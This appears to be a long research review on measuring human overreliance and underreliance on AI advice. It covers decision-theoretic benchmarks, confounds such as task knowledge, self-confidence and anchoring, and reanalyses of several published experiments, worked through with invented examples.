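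*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* argues that the usual definition can also suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose a worker gets 130 of 200 cases right alone, a model gets 160 right, and the worker gets 150 right with the model's help. She would have done better by always following the model. But if she followed 35 of its 40 wrong predictions and rejected 15 of its 160 right ones, 35 of her 50 mistakes count as overreliance, and a researcher might conclude that she should follow it less.

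*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers should compare people's choices with the best choice they could have made from the information they received. To work out that choice, participants need to know the payoffs and enough about how the predictions relate to the truth. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only ten gave participants this information in at least one condition. Some researchers told participants the model's accuracy on test data but then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different, which misled anyone who believed the stated figure.

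Hullman and colleagues describe four ways people can fall short of the best choice. People may start with wrong beliefs, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose badly given that conclusion. Someone who makes only the last mistake may understand the model's errors perfectly. The researchers don't expect people to be fully rational, but they need a clear standard to compare people's choices against. If participants have their own knowledge, the standard has to include it, for example by using the answers they gave before seeing the prediction.

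### Splitting the loss in two

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, turns this standard into a calculation. It considers someone who chooses between her own answer and the model's, and it uses four quantities:

- The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which she takes the model's answer. In an answer-first design, this is the switch rate.
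- The *rational baseline* is the payoff from always using her own answers or always using the model's, whichever is higher. Ruth gets 155 cases right alone and the model gets 160, so her baseline is 160.
- The *rational benchmark* is the expected payoff of someone who sees the case and both answers, knows how they relate to the truth, and always picks the better bet. For Ruth this is 170, made up of 80 graduates and 90 other people. She can therefore gain at most ten right answers over the baseline.
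- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best payoff someone could expect if she took the model's answer exactly as often as the real person did, but in the most suitable cases.

A person's shortfall from the rational benchmark then has two parts. *Reliance loss* is the difference between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, and comes from following the model too much or too little overall. *Discrimination loss* is the difference between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual payoff, and comes from following the model in the wrong cases. The table shows four ways Ruth might handle her 65 disagreements with the model. When she switches on only some of the disagreements in a group, she picks them at random.

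| Ruth's behaviour | Switches on graduates (of 40) | Switches on others (of 25) | Expected right answers | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 0 | 25 | 170 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 40 | 25 | 160 | 160 | 10 | 0 |
| Follows too often | 20 | 25 | 165 | 165 | 5 | 0 |
| Follows in the wrong cases | 20 | 5 | 153 | 170 | 0 | 17 |

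These losses are measured in right answers. To express them as percentages, the framework divides them by ten, the most right answers Ruth could gain over the baseline, so always following the AI gives a reliance loss of 100%.

Discrimination loss is the part most closely related to understanding of model errors, but it is not an exact measure of it. If Ruth always follows the model, her discrimination loss is zero because she never chooses which cases to follow it on. She may not know that the model is weak on graduates, but this ignorance would appear as reliance loss. In the last row, she may know the model's record perfectly but misjudge her own. If she thinks she is right about 60% of graduates and 95% of everyone else, it makes sense for her to favour the model on graduates and herself elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that discrimination loss mixes errors about the AI with errors about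 oneself.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different, as with hotel reviews, so the framework calculates an upper and a lower estimate. The upper estimate assumes that a perfectly informed person could have known the observed results in advance. If each of Ruth's 200 cases were unique, it would assume she could settle every disagreement correctly, giving a benchmark of 190 instead of 170. This brings back the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove. The lower estimate groups similar cases and tests the resulting rule on data held back for testing. The researchers used the upper estimate in their main reanalyses of three earlier experiments and confirmed their conclusions with the lower one.

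In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from also having people's answers. People who learned the AI's overall accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the important words. Overall accuracy is the same for every review, so they can't have used it to tell which predictions were wrong. Discrimination loss shrinks automatically as people come close to following every prediction, which may explain part of the difference.

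In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve people's answers to law-school admission questions because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it too much, but this hurt their performance very little. Choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its advice hurt their performance far more, so simply making them more cautious would not have helped much.

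In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the right level without making them better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

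### Later uses of the benchmark

If advice could barely improve people's decisions, their poor use of it is weak evidence about their understanding. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a piece of information could add to the decisions people already make. For Ruth, the model's predictions could add 15 right answers to the 155 she gets alone, if she also uses the difference between the groups. In the paper's experiment, people's decisions improved more when they had a model with more to add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise distinguishes between the gain from using an AI's advice optimally and the gain people actually get, since they may give the advice too much or too little weight.

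Measuring how often bad outcomes occur can reveal different problems from measuring how much harm they do. In the simulations of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), good AI on hard tasks produced the highest regret (0.441) but a fairly low overreliance rate (0.119). Poor AI on hard tasks produced the highest overreliance rate (0.280) but much less regret (0.167), because the simulated people would have done badly on their own too.

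A good outcome can also make a bad decision hard to detect. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) used expected cost to grade language models' decisions about whether to test a partner before relying on it. Testing was the better choice in 42 scenarios and the worse choice in 32. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and could reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, but six of the seven models chose to test. One of the six saw its partner pass and then made the best possible choices, so its later record did not show that testing had been a mistake.

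### Why researchers still count outcomes

Outcome measures remain the norm, and Raees and Papangelis use them in their own definitions of overreliance and underreliance. Researchers can compute these measures from only the prediction, the correct answer and the person's choice. For the rational benchmark, they also need the person's unaided answers, the payoffs and an estimate of what the person could have known. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI for lawyers, defends measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, for any tool and task. These rates are also easier to compare across studies than a loss that depends on each study's payoffs and participants, as long as researchers divide by the same kinds of trial.

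The argument is strongest where errors do serious harm and checking is quick. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented. Looking up a citation takes minutes, so relying on these without checking was a bad strategy that also turned out badly. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) concentrates on overreliance because a health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while excessive caution is usually safer. This difference in harm can justify giving one rate more weight, but it doesn't make that rate a better measure of what people understand.

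People who can't check whether an AI's prediction is right can still make errors when they follow the best rule available to them, so zero errors is the wrong target. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI, gives 0% as the optimal rate of both overreliance and underreliance, but says this requires a well-calibrated AI and discerning users. Following her best rule, Ruth still rejects the model in 15 of the 35 cases where only it is right and follows it in five of the 30 where only she is right. By Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, her relative AI reliance is 57% and her relative self-reliance is 83%, and she can't raise either without getting fewer answers right overall.

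When a conversation with a language model has no single correct answer, a rational benchmark would be hard to define, so Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether people achieve their goals. But by that standard, a patient who follows excellent advice and stays ill would count as overreliant.

Luck matters less in experiments that compare groups. If researchers randomly assign people to two displays and show them the same cases, a misleading case affects both groups. A difference in outcome rates can then show that the display changed people's behaviour, but not whether it taught them anything about the model's errors. Researchers can also report the rates that a well-informed person with a participant's abilities would have produced. A well-informed person with Ruth's abilities would reject 25 of the model's 40 errors, and one with Ana's would reject none. If both women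 follow the model on all 40, Ana has done as well as she could, while Ruth has misjudged the model or herself, or decided that working out her own answers wasn't worth the effort.

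## Ruling out other reasons for following or rejecting advice

In the invented set of 100 income cases, person B followed 74 of the model's 80 right predictions and rejected 14 of its 20 wrong ones. A person D who never looks at the model's predictions could correctly answer 74 of the 80 cases the model gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. D's final answers would produce the same table as B's, and so the same scores.

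When people can partly do a task on their own, their knowledge of the task could explain their score. A researcher who wants to attribute the score to knowledge of the model therefore has to rule out knowledge of the task, as well as effort, self-confidence, anchoring and a general tendency to trust or distrust machines.

### What people would have answered anyway

Recording unaided answers to the same cases separates B from D, because B changes 15 answers after seeing the model's predictions and D changes none. It also makes B's record less impressive, because all of B's improvement came from accepting right predictions and none came from rejecting wrong ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* points out that researchers can't separate reliance from what would have happened without the AI's advice unless they measure performance both before and after it.

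People tend to defend an answer once they have given it, so some researchers give the same cases to separate groups, one with the AI's advice and one without. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, people with advice were right about 5.5 percentage points more often than people without it when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less often when it was wrong. This is roughly what would happen if advice made people slightly more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. People without advice also disagreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and the difference was about as large as for people with advice. However, comparing groups gives only averages, so it can't show what a particular person would have answered without the advice.

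Researchers without any unaided answers sometimes estimate how much agreement to expect by coincidence. If a person and a model make unrelated mistakes on a yes-or-no task, they will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

expected agreement = (person's accuracy × model's accuracy) + (person's error rate × model's error rate)

The table applies this to B and to person C, who also ended with an agreement rate of 80%.

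| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 75% | 65% |
| Agreement expected by coincidence | 65% | 59% |
| Actual agreement of first answers with the model | 65% | 75% |
| Agreement of final answers with the model | 80% | 80% |

The formula works for B but not for C, who makes many of the same mistakes as the model. It gives 21 points for the model's effect on C's agreement, but the true effect is five. People and models often find the same cases hard, so the formula will usually exaggerate the model's influence. Using people's actual unaided answers is much safer.

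*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, an experiment with ChatGPT, records whether a student's final answer matched ChatGPT's and whether the student had switched from a different answer. But its main measure of harmful reliance counts every final answer that matches a wrong recommendation, including those from students who had already made the same mistake.

### Taking task knowledge away

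Chen and colleagues tried to remove people's knowledge of the task altogether. They asked 242 participants to judge whether people earned more than $50,000, with the help of an AI's prediction and an explanation that named the feature behind it. Of these participants, 136 saw two features, education and age. The other 106 saw them labeled only "feature A" and "feature B", with values such as 0.85 and 0.13 in place of a master's degree and an age of 25.

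Participants agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time when they couldn't see the names and 54.32% when they could. This fits the theorems, which imply that someone who knows nothing about a task does best by following the model. But the paper's appendix also lists the hidden-names group's agreement for each kind of case, and those figures average about 45%, which contradicts the 70.64% figure and would reverse the result.

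Knowledge about incomes was not the only difference between the groups. The hidden-names group read that a neural network had combined age, education and many other factors into the two features, which may have made the AI sound more capable. The other group had just answered questions about how education and age relate to income, which may have made them rely more on their own beliefs.

The choice of cases shaped the agreement rates too. Every profile described either someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or someone aged 46 to 49 with only a middle-school education. Chen and colleagues expected participants to believe that income rises with education and age, and that education matters more. Seventy of the 136 participants held these beliefs, which would naturally lead them to answer "above" for the young graduate and "below" for the older person. The table shows how often these 70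 agreed with the AI. Each saw two cases of every kind, so each row covers 140 decisions.

| Prediction for the young graduate | Prediction for the older person | Feature named in the explanation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Below | Education | 90.71% |
| Above | Below | Age | 83.57% |
| Below | Above | Age | 25.00% |
| Below | Above | Education | 22.14% |

Half the predictions contradict what these participants already believed. If they had ignored the AI and judged by education alone, they would have agreed with it half the time, and their actual average was 55%. If six of the eight predictions had fitted their beliefs instead of four, and they had treated each kind of prediction as before, their agreement would have been about 71%, the same as the hidden-names group's. So the gap between 54% and 71% depends on how many surprising predictions the researchers chose to include.

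Agreement differs by more than 65 points between the first row and the third or fourth, but the predictions differ too, so people who never read an explanation would show the same pattern. The first two rows have the same predictions and differ only in the explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that only this comparison shows the effect of an explanation that fits people's beliefs. Participants agreed with the AI in 127 of 140 decisions when the explanation named education and in 117 when it named age. Most of the difference came from the young graduates. When the AI predicted a high income for them, 52 of the 70 participants agreed if the reason was their age, compared with 60 if it was their education.

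(The last two rows also share their predictions, and agreement differs by only four decisions. But each of those explanations conflicts with one of the two beliefs, so neither fits better overall.)

The explanation therefore affected whether people followed the AI, though much less than their own view of the answer did. The experiment can't show that the explanation helped them recognise errors, because Chen and colleagues invented the model's predictions and explanations and analysed agreement instead of accuracy. An odd explanation might make people reject a prediction, and a persuasive one might make them accept it, whether or not the prediction is right.

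### Making people think

Someone who knows enough to catch an error may not bother to look for it. *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested whether interfaces that made people think would change how often they followed wrong advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement of similar flavour. They chose each from about ten options.

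A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates. The 199 participants each worked through two blocks of 12 scored questions, usually with a different kind of help in each, and three of the AI's suggestions in each block were wrong. There were six conditions:

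- No AI.
- Two simple displays that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of which also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- Three "cognitive forcing" designs. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make a decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove. The paper doesn't report the first row, but you can estimate it from the overall accuracy and the accuracy when the AI was wrong.

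| | No AI | Simple displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right: correct choice | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| AI wrong: correct choice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: another wrong choice | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: correct choice | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the simple displays, people followed about 72% of the AI's right suggestions and 64% of its wrong ones. People without the AI correctly answered about half of the questions it got wrong, so this small gap doesn't show that people couldn't recognise its errors. These rates reflected both how much people knew about food and how far they used that knowledge.

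The forcing designs widened the gap between following right and wrong suggestions from about 8 to 19 points, so people became more selective, not just more suspicious. They could do this without learning anything about the AI, because anyone who looked at the photograph could notice that the AI had missed the rice. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without it, so even the wider gap understates what they knew.

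More thinking may not be the whole explanation, either. People who decided before seeing the suggestion may have stuck to their first answer, and people who never clicked to see the suggestion had none to follow. Only the 30-second wait avoids both problems. The three designs did not differ significantly, but a study of this size could easily miss real differences.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. With the simple displays, the high group followed 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions and the low group followed 50%. The two groups gave the correct answer about equally rarely (8% and 9%), so the difference doesn't show that the low group was better at spotting errors. The low group more often chose another wrong ingredient, perhaps through carelessness or because they knew less about food. With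 ten options, a researcher has to check what people chose instead of the AI's answer before counting a rejection as a success.

People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The forcing designs were only slightly less popular on average. When participants rated whether they would like to use the system frequently, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 out of 5 and the simple displays 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop was clearer in the high group, which gained most from the forcing designs, from 3.75 to 3.44. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, a commentator warns that users of consumer applications typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. A score from a forcing design may therefore measure people's ability better than it predicts their behavior.

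*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs may not have made people think any harder, so the failure doesn't show that they lacked the knowledge to catch errors. Researchers need a separate measure of effort, such as how long people spent on each case or whether they opened the evidence.

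Making checking easier can also show whether effort is the obstacle. People rely on an AI less when checking its answer takes less effort than solving the task, according to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* asked people to find the shortest path through a network or correct mistakes in short texts. Partial explanations, meant to make people think, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If people catch more errors when checking is easier, their earlier failures were at least partly due to the effort of checking.

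Researchers can also ask a question that people can't answer by copying the AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only trial studied athletes. An AI might correctly say that the evidence is insufficient, and a person could repeat this without reading anything. Trattner suggests asking instead which change to the trial would alter that verdict. People have to examine the evidence to answer this, whether or not they trust the AI. However, the question tests whether they can judge the evidence, not whether they know when the AI fails. The proposal is also so far based only on a theoretical model and simulations.

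### Confidence in oneself

A person who follows wrong advice may overestimate the AI or underestimate her own ability. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that researchers often consider only the first explanation. Ana and Ruth knew the same things about the model, but their different abilities gave them reason to treat it differently. A difference in how highly they rated their own abilities would have had the same effect.

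Self-confidence could also explain the part of B's record that their unaided answers don't explain. B switched to the model's answer in 14 of the 20 disagreements where the model was right and in only one of the 15 where it was wrong. This pattern could reflect skill at judging the model, but it would also appear if B felt unsure of exactly the 15 first answers they changed. In that case, B would have recognised their own weak answers without judging the predictions at all.

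To test this, a researcher can ask people how confident they are in their answers before showing them the model's predictions, then compare cases where they disagreed with the model but were equally confident. If B still switches more often when the model is right, something other than that initial confidence is guiding B's choice. If the difference disappears, B's switches give no evidence that B knows anything about the model.

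In their first study, Ma and colleagues had 94 people make 20 income judgements each. For each judgement, people gave an answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's answer. The researchers measured how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy. Someone who reports being 90% sure about ten cases and gets seven right has a gap of 20 points. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps across confidence levels, weighted by the number of cases at each level. People with larger calibration errors tended to have higher rates of both underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and overreliance (0.34).

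This may partly reflect differences in skill. Both rates count wrong final answers, whether or not the AI influenced them, so people who are bad at the task tend to score higher on both. They also tend to have larger calibration errors. If two people always say they are 80% sure, and one is right 75% of the time and the other 60%, their errors are 5 and 20 percentage points. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance rates depend on how well people do alone.

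Changing people's confidence is a stronger test. In another study, 57 of 117 people first practised on 20 cases. After each case, they learned the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a summary. Later, when they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the untrained group to choose the answer given with higher confidence. This suggests that self-confidence affects reliance. The trained group also underrelied on the AI less, but its overreliance was not detectably different.

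But the practice had also taught the trained group about incomes. Their first answers were right 78% of the time, more often than the AI's (75%) or the untrained group's. They switched to the AI's answer about as often as the untrained group did, and were no more accurate than that group in cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI. Underreliance may therefore have fallen mostly because they knew more answers. To test this, a researcher could give both groups the same practice cases and correct answers, but give only one group feedback about its own confidence.

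Siding with whoever is more confident also led the trained group to make more errors when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Even a well-calibrated AI will produce such cases, so these errors don't show that people misused the confidence scores.

### Anchoring and general attitudes

Anchoring on the prediction and commitment to a first answer both change how often people follow advice, whatever they know about the model. *Beyond AI advice* shows how large the effect of commitment can be. For cases where a person's first answer conflicted with the AI's, it compares how often that person switched with how often a second person, who had answered the same case without seeing the AI's advice, had sided with the AI.

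| | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with the AI when it was wrong | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Second person, without seeing it | 71% | 53% | 0.48 |

The first person rejected 80% of the wrong advice but also 66% of the right advice, which suggests that they were mostly defending their first answer. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and didn't know the AI's answer, but sided with it far more often. Judging by these averages, both distinguished right from wrong about equally well, so knowing the task is enough to tell them apart to this degree.

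Researchers can detect anchoring by randomly varying whether people answer before or after seeing the prediction. If people follow many more predictions in one order than in the other, the order accounts for part of their score. Comparing *d*′ between the two orders then shows whether the order affected how well people told right predictions from wrong ones, or only how willing they were to follow predictions.

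Some people also follow machines more readily than others. Raees and Papangelis describe *automation bias*, in which people follow a system because they believe it is superior, and *algorithm aversion*, in which they avoid it because they believe it is inferior. A general attitude like this should affect how often people follow both right and wrong predictions, so it will change the criterion but leave *d*′ roughly the same.

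Such an attitude is harder to identify from a trust questionnaire. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports the same fact-checking experiment as *Show me the evidence*, some participants said they had judged the AI's reliability case by case, looking for logical fallacies in its explanations or for the sources of uncertainty it listed. Their trust ratings may therefore have reflected what they saw during the task as much as an attitude they brought to it. It would help to ask about trust before the first trial and to test whether the same people also readily follow an unrelated system.

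One design controls for most of these causes together by extending Chen and colleagues' comparison. Researchers show everyone the same cases and the same predictions, but randomly vary what they tell people about the model's record. One group learns that the model is right about 60% of young graduates and 90% of everyone else, and the other group learns the reverse. (The researchers need a separate model for each group, with the stated record, so that neither description is false. They then compare the groups only on cases where both models make the same prediction.)

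If the first group follows fewer predictions about graduates, knowledge of incomes, general attitudes and confidence before the experiment can't explain it, because random assignment makes these equal on average. People may still catch errors by thinking harder about graduates, but they would think harder because of what they know about the model. If the groups behave alike, people may have ignored the information or expected to do even worse than the model on their own.

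| Cause | How it shows in the data | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task | People without the AI disagree with its wrong predictions just as often | Unaided answers or a group without AI |
| Lack of effort | People catch more errors when they have to think or can check easily | A delay before the prediction, easier checking, a record of time spent |
| Self-confidence | People switch when they doubt their own answer, whether or not the model is right | Confidence ratings before the prediction, with comparisons at equal confidence |
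| Anchoring | The order of answer and prediction changes how often people follow | Random assignment to each order |
| General trust or distrust | A person follows right and wrong predictions at similarly high or low rates | *d*′ for each person, trust ratings before the task, a second system |

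## Following how reliance changes as people meet the model's errors

Researchers can let people see a model's errors for themselves, rather than telling them where it fails, and track how their reliance changes. Someone who learns that the model does badly on young graduates should follow it less and less on them, but about as often as before on everyone else.

Suppose three workers each judge 80 young graduates and 80 other people in four equal blocks, and see the correct answer after every case. The table shows the share of the model's predictions they follow.

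| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, graduates | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 55% |
| Eva, everyone else | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Finn, graduates | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Finn, everyone else | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Gita, graduates | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 55% |
| Gita, everyone else | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 55% |

Eva and Finn have the same averages, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart by averages alone. But Finn rejected many predictions about graduates in the first block, when he had seen few of the model's errors. He probably arrived with his own views about what graduates earn. Gita's reliance fell everywhere, so she may have lost trust in the model, or grown tired of the task, without learning where the model is weak.

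Eva's curve is what we would expect from someone who has learned where the model fails. But the correct answers that revealed the model's errors also told her what young graduates earn, so she may have become better at judging incomes and learned nothing about the model. Someone like Ana, who knows about the weakness but would do even worse on her own, would show no change in reliance, so a flat curve doesn't prove that a person is unaware of the model's errors.

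### Learning when to override Marvin

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game that avoids both problems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

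Accepting a correct recommendation earned four cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. A worker who spotted a weakness in Marvin had a strong reason to compute instead in those cases.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After an early mistake, one worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its answers about small blue ones. Later she learned to override those too, then made a mistake on another small red circle. From then on, she overrode Marvin on every small circle and made the best choice every time.

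Her average for the session would show only that she overrode Marvin on some of the small circles. The order of her choices suggests which rule she was using at each stage. Her first rule was too narrow because it covered only red circles. Other workers might start with one that is too broad, such as overriding Marvin on every small object.

On average, workers' earnings moved closer to those of someone who knew Marvin's pattern from the start. Workers scored higher when a single combination of features described all the errors (red squares, for example) than when it took two (red squares and small circles). They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

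The consistency of the errors also mattered. The table shows four versions and, for each, the average gain or loss from accepting Marvin's answer, calculated from the payoffs.

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the pattern | Error rate on other objects | Accepting when the object fits | Accepting when it doesn't | Workers' choices over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Improved |
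| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Improved |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Improved |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Barely improved |

In the first three versions, the share of workers making the right choice rose towards 100%. In the last, it stayed close to 50%. Bansal and colleagues concluded that people struggle to learn a pattern when errors occur on both sides of it. That may be true, but the payoffs could also explain the result. In the last version, a worker who had learned the pattern gained only one cent on average by accepting Marvin's answer about an object that didn't fit, and she risked losing 16. If she disliked the risk and computed every time, she would appear not to have learned the pattern.

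The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't taking the game seriously. Anyone who tried hard but never found the pattern would have scored badly too, so the results probably exaggerate how well people learn. Removing these workers left only about 19 of the 25 hired for each version.

Real models' errors rarely follow a pattern as simple as Marvin's. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a model's errors can look haphazard to the person using it. The model may get some unusual cases wrong because it follows a simpler rule, the person and the model may see different features, or the outcome may be partly unpredictable. All three probably apply to predicting incomes, which could help explain why the workers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, who also saw the correct answer after every case, showed no sign of learning where their model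 was weak. Few researchers have tested such explanations. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### Judging a model without seeing the answers

Outside a game, people may never find out whether the model was right. For instance, a college that rejects an applicant can't see how well they would have done there.

Sometimes people at least know how accurate a model is overall. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust was affected by both the model's stated accuracy, measured on held-out data, and the accuracy they observed when using it. The study measured trust partly by how often people changed their answers to match the model's. But a single accuracy figure can raise or lower reliance on the model in every kind of case, as happened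 with Gita, without helping anyone pick out the young graduates.

When people have no information about a model's accuracy, they may judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with data from speed-dating events. Participants read a profile of someone who had been on a speed date, guessed whether that person wanted to see their date again, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

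In the first experiment, 301 people judged 20 cases on which earlier participants had felt confident, and then ten on which earlier participants had felt unsure. Nobody learned the correct answers. Three models were each right on 70% of the first 20 cases, but one was designed to agree with most people's answers on 40% of those cases, another on 70%, and the third on 100%. All three made identical predictions on the last ten cases.

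People who had encountered the most agreeable model followed the model's predictions more often than people who had encountered the least agreeable one, both when the predictions were right and when they were wrong. They also rated their model as more accurate and more competent, although the models were equally accurate. Experience had therefore changed people's reliance in a way that could easily be mistaken for learning.

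A model's agreement with someone's confident answers can still be useful evidence of its accuracy when those answers are nearly always right, because a model that keeps contradicting them is probably making mistakes. But people who are often confidently wrong will, if they judge models by agreement, rely on those that share their errors and neglect those that could correct them.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin revealed to 466 people, between the two sets of cases, that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often they had agreed with the model earlier had no clear overall effect. With the 80% model, people who had often disagreed with it seemed to follow it slightly more, though this difference could be due to chance.

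Lu and Yin suggest that these people may have begun to doubt themselves, and they had reason to. If a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and a person agrees with it on half of them, the person must be right on between 30% and 70%. If the person agrees with it on 80%, they must be right on at least 60%. Learning the model's accuracy thus tells people something about their own, so a change in reliance could come from a new view of the model or of themselves.

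A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance, but only if they had also felt sure when they agreed. This result is less certain because the researchers had to exclude 94 of the 402 participants to keep agreement levels similar across groups.

### Advisors that are always right or always wrong

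Jones and colleagues followed people through a series of conversations with an advisor, which in most conditions was a language model. Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It falls.)

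Participants then discussed five of these questions with the advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, the advisor was right every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's first answer on two of the four and contradicted it on the other two. On the fifth question, it always contradicted the participant's first answer.

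The table shows how many people adopted the advisor's answer on the fifth question, grouped by the advisor's record on the first four. In experiment 3, some people received only a bare hint, a single message that gave an answer but no argument.

| Experiment | People | Saw correct answers? | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
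| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, bare hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, bare hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People relied more on a language model with a better record if they saw the correct answer after each question, but its record made no detectable difference if they didn't. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed, but experiment 3, in which people were randomly assigned to see the answers or not, had the same result.

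Rows from different experiments aren't directly comparable because the fifth question differed. In experiments 1 and 2, the person felt unsure about it, and the advisor was right about half the time. In experiment 3, it was the question the person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor was always wrong. In experiment 4, people were confident but had an even chance of being right.

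The choice of questions also affects the learning curves. The next table shows how often people in experiment 1 adopted the advisor's answer when it contradicted theirs.

| Advisor's record | First question | Fourth question | Fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Half right | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

On the first question, the always-right advisor persuaded 24 percentage points more people than the always-wrong one. Neither advisor had a record yet, so this gap can't be evidence that people had learned anything about them. By the fourth question the gap had grown by 36 points, to 60, and this increase is better evidence of learning. An average over the first four questions would have mixed the initial gap with the increase.

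Reliance on the always-wrong advisor then seems to recover, from 35% to 61%, although people had just seen it make another mistake. This is probably because their average confidence in their own answers fell from 91% on the first four questions to 21% on the fifth. Researchers comparing early and late reliance should randomize the order of cases, so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones.

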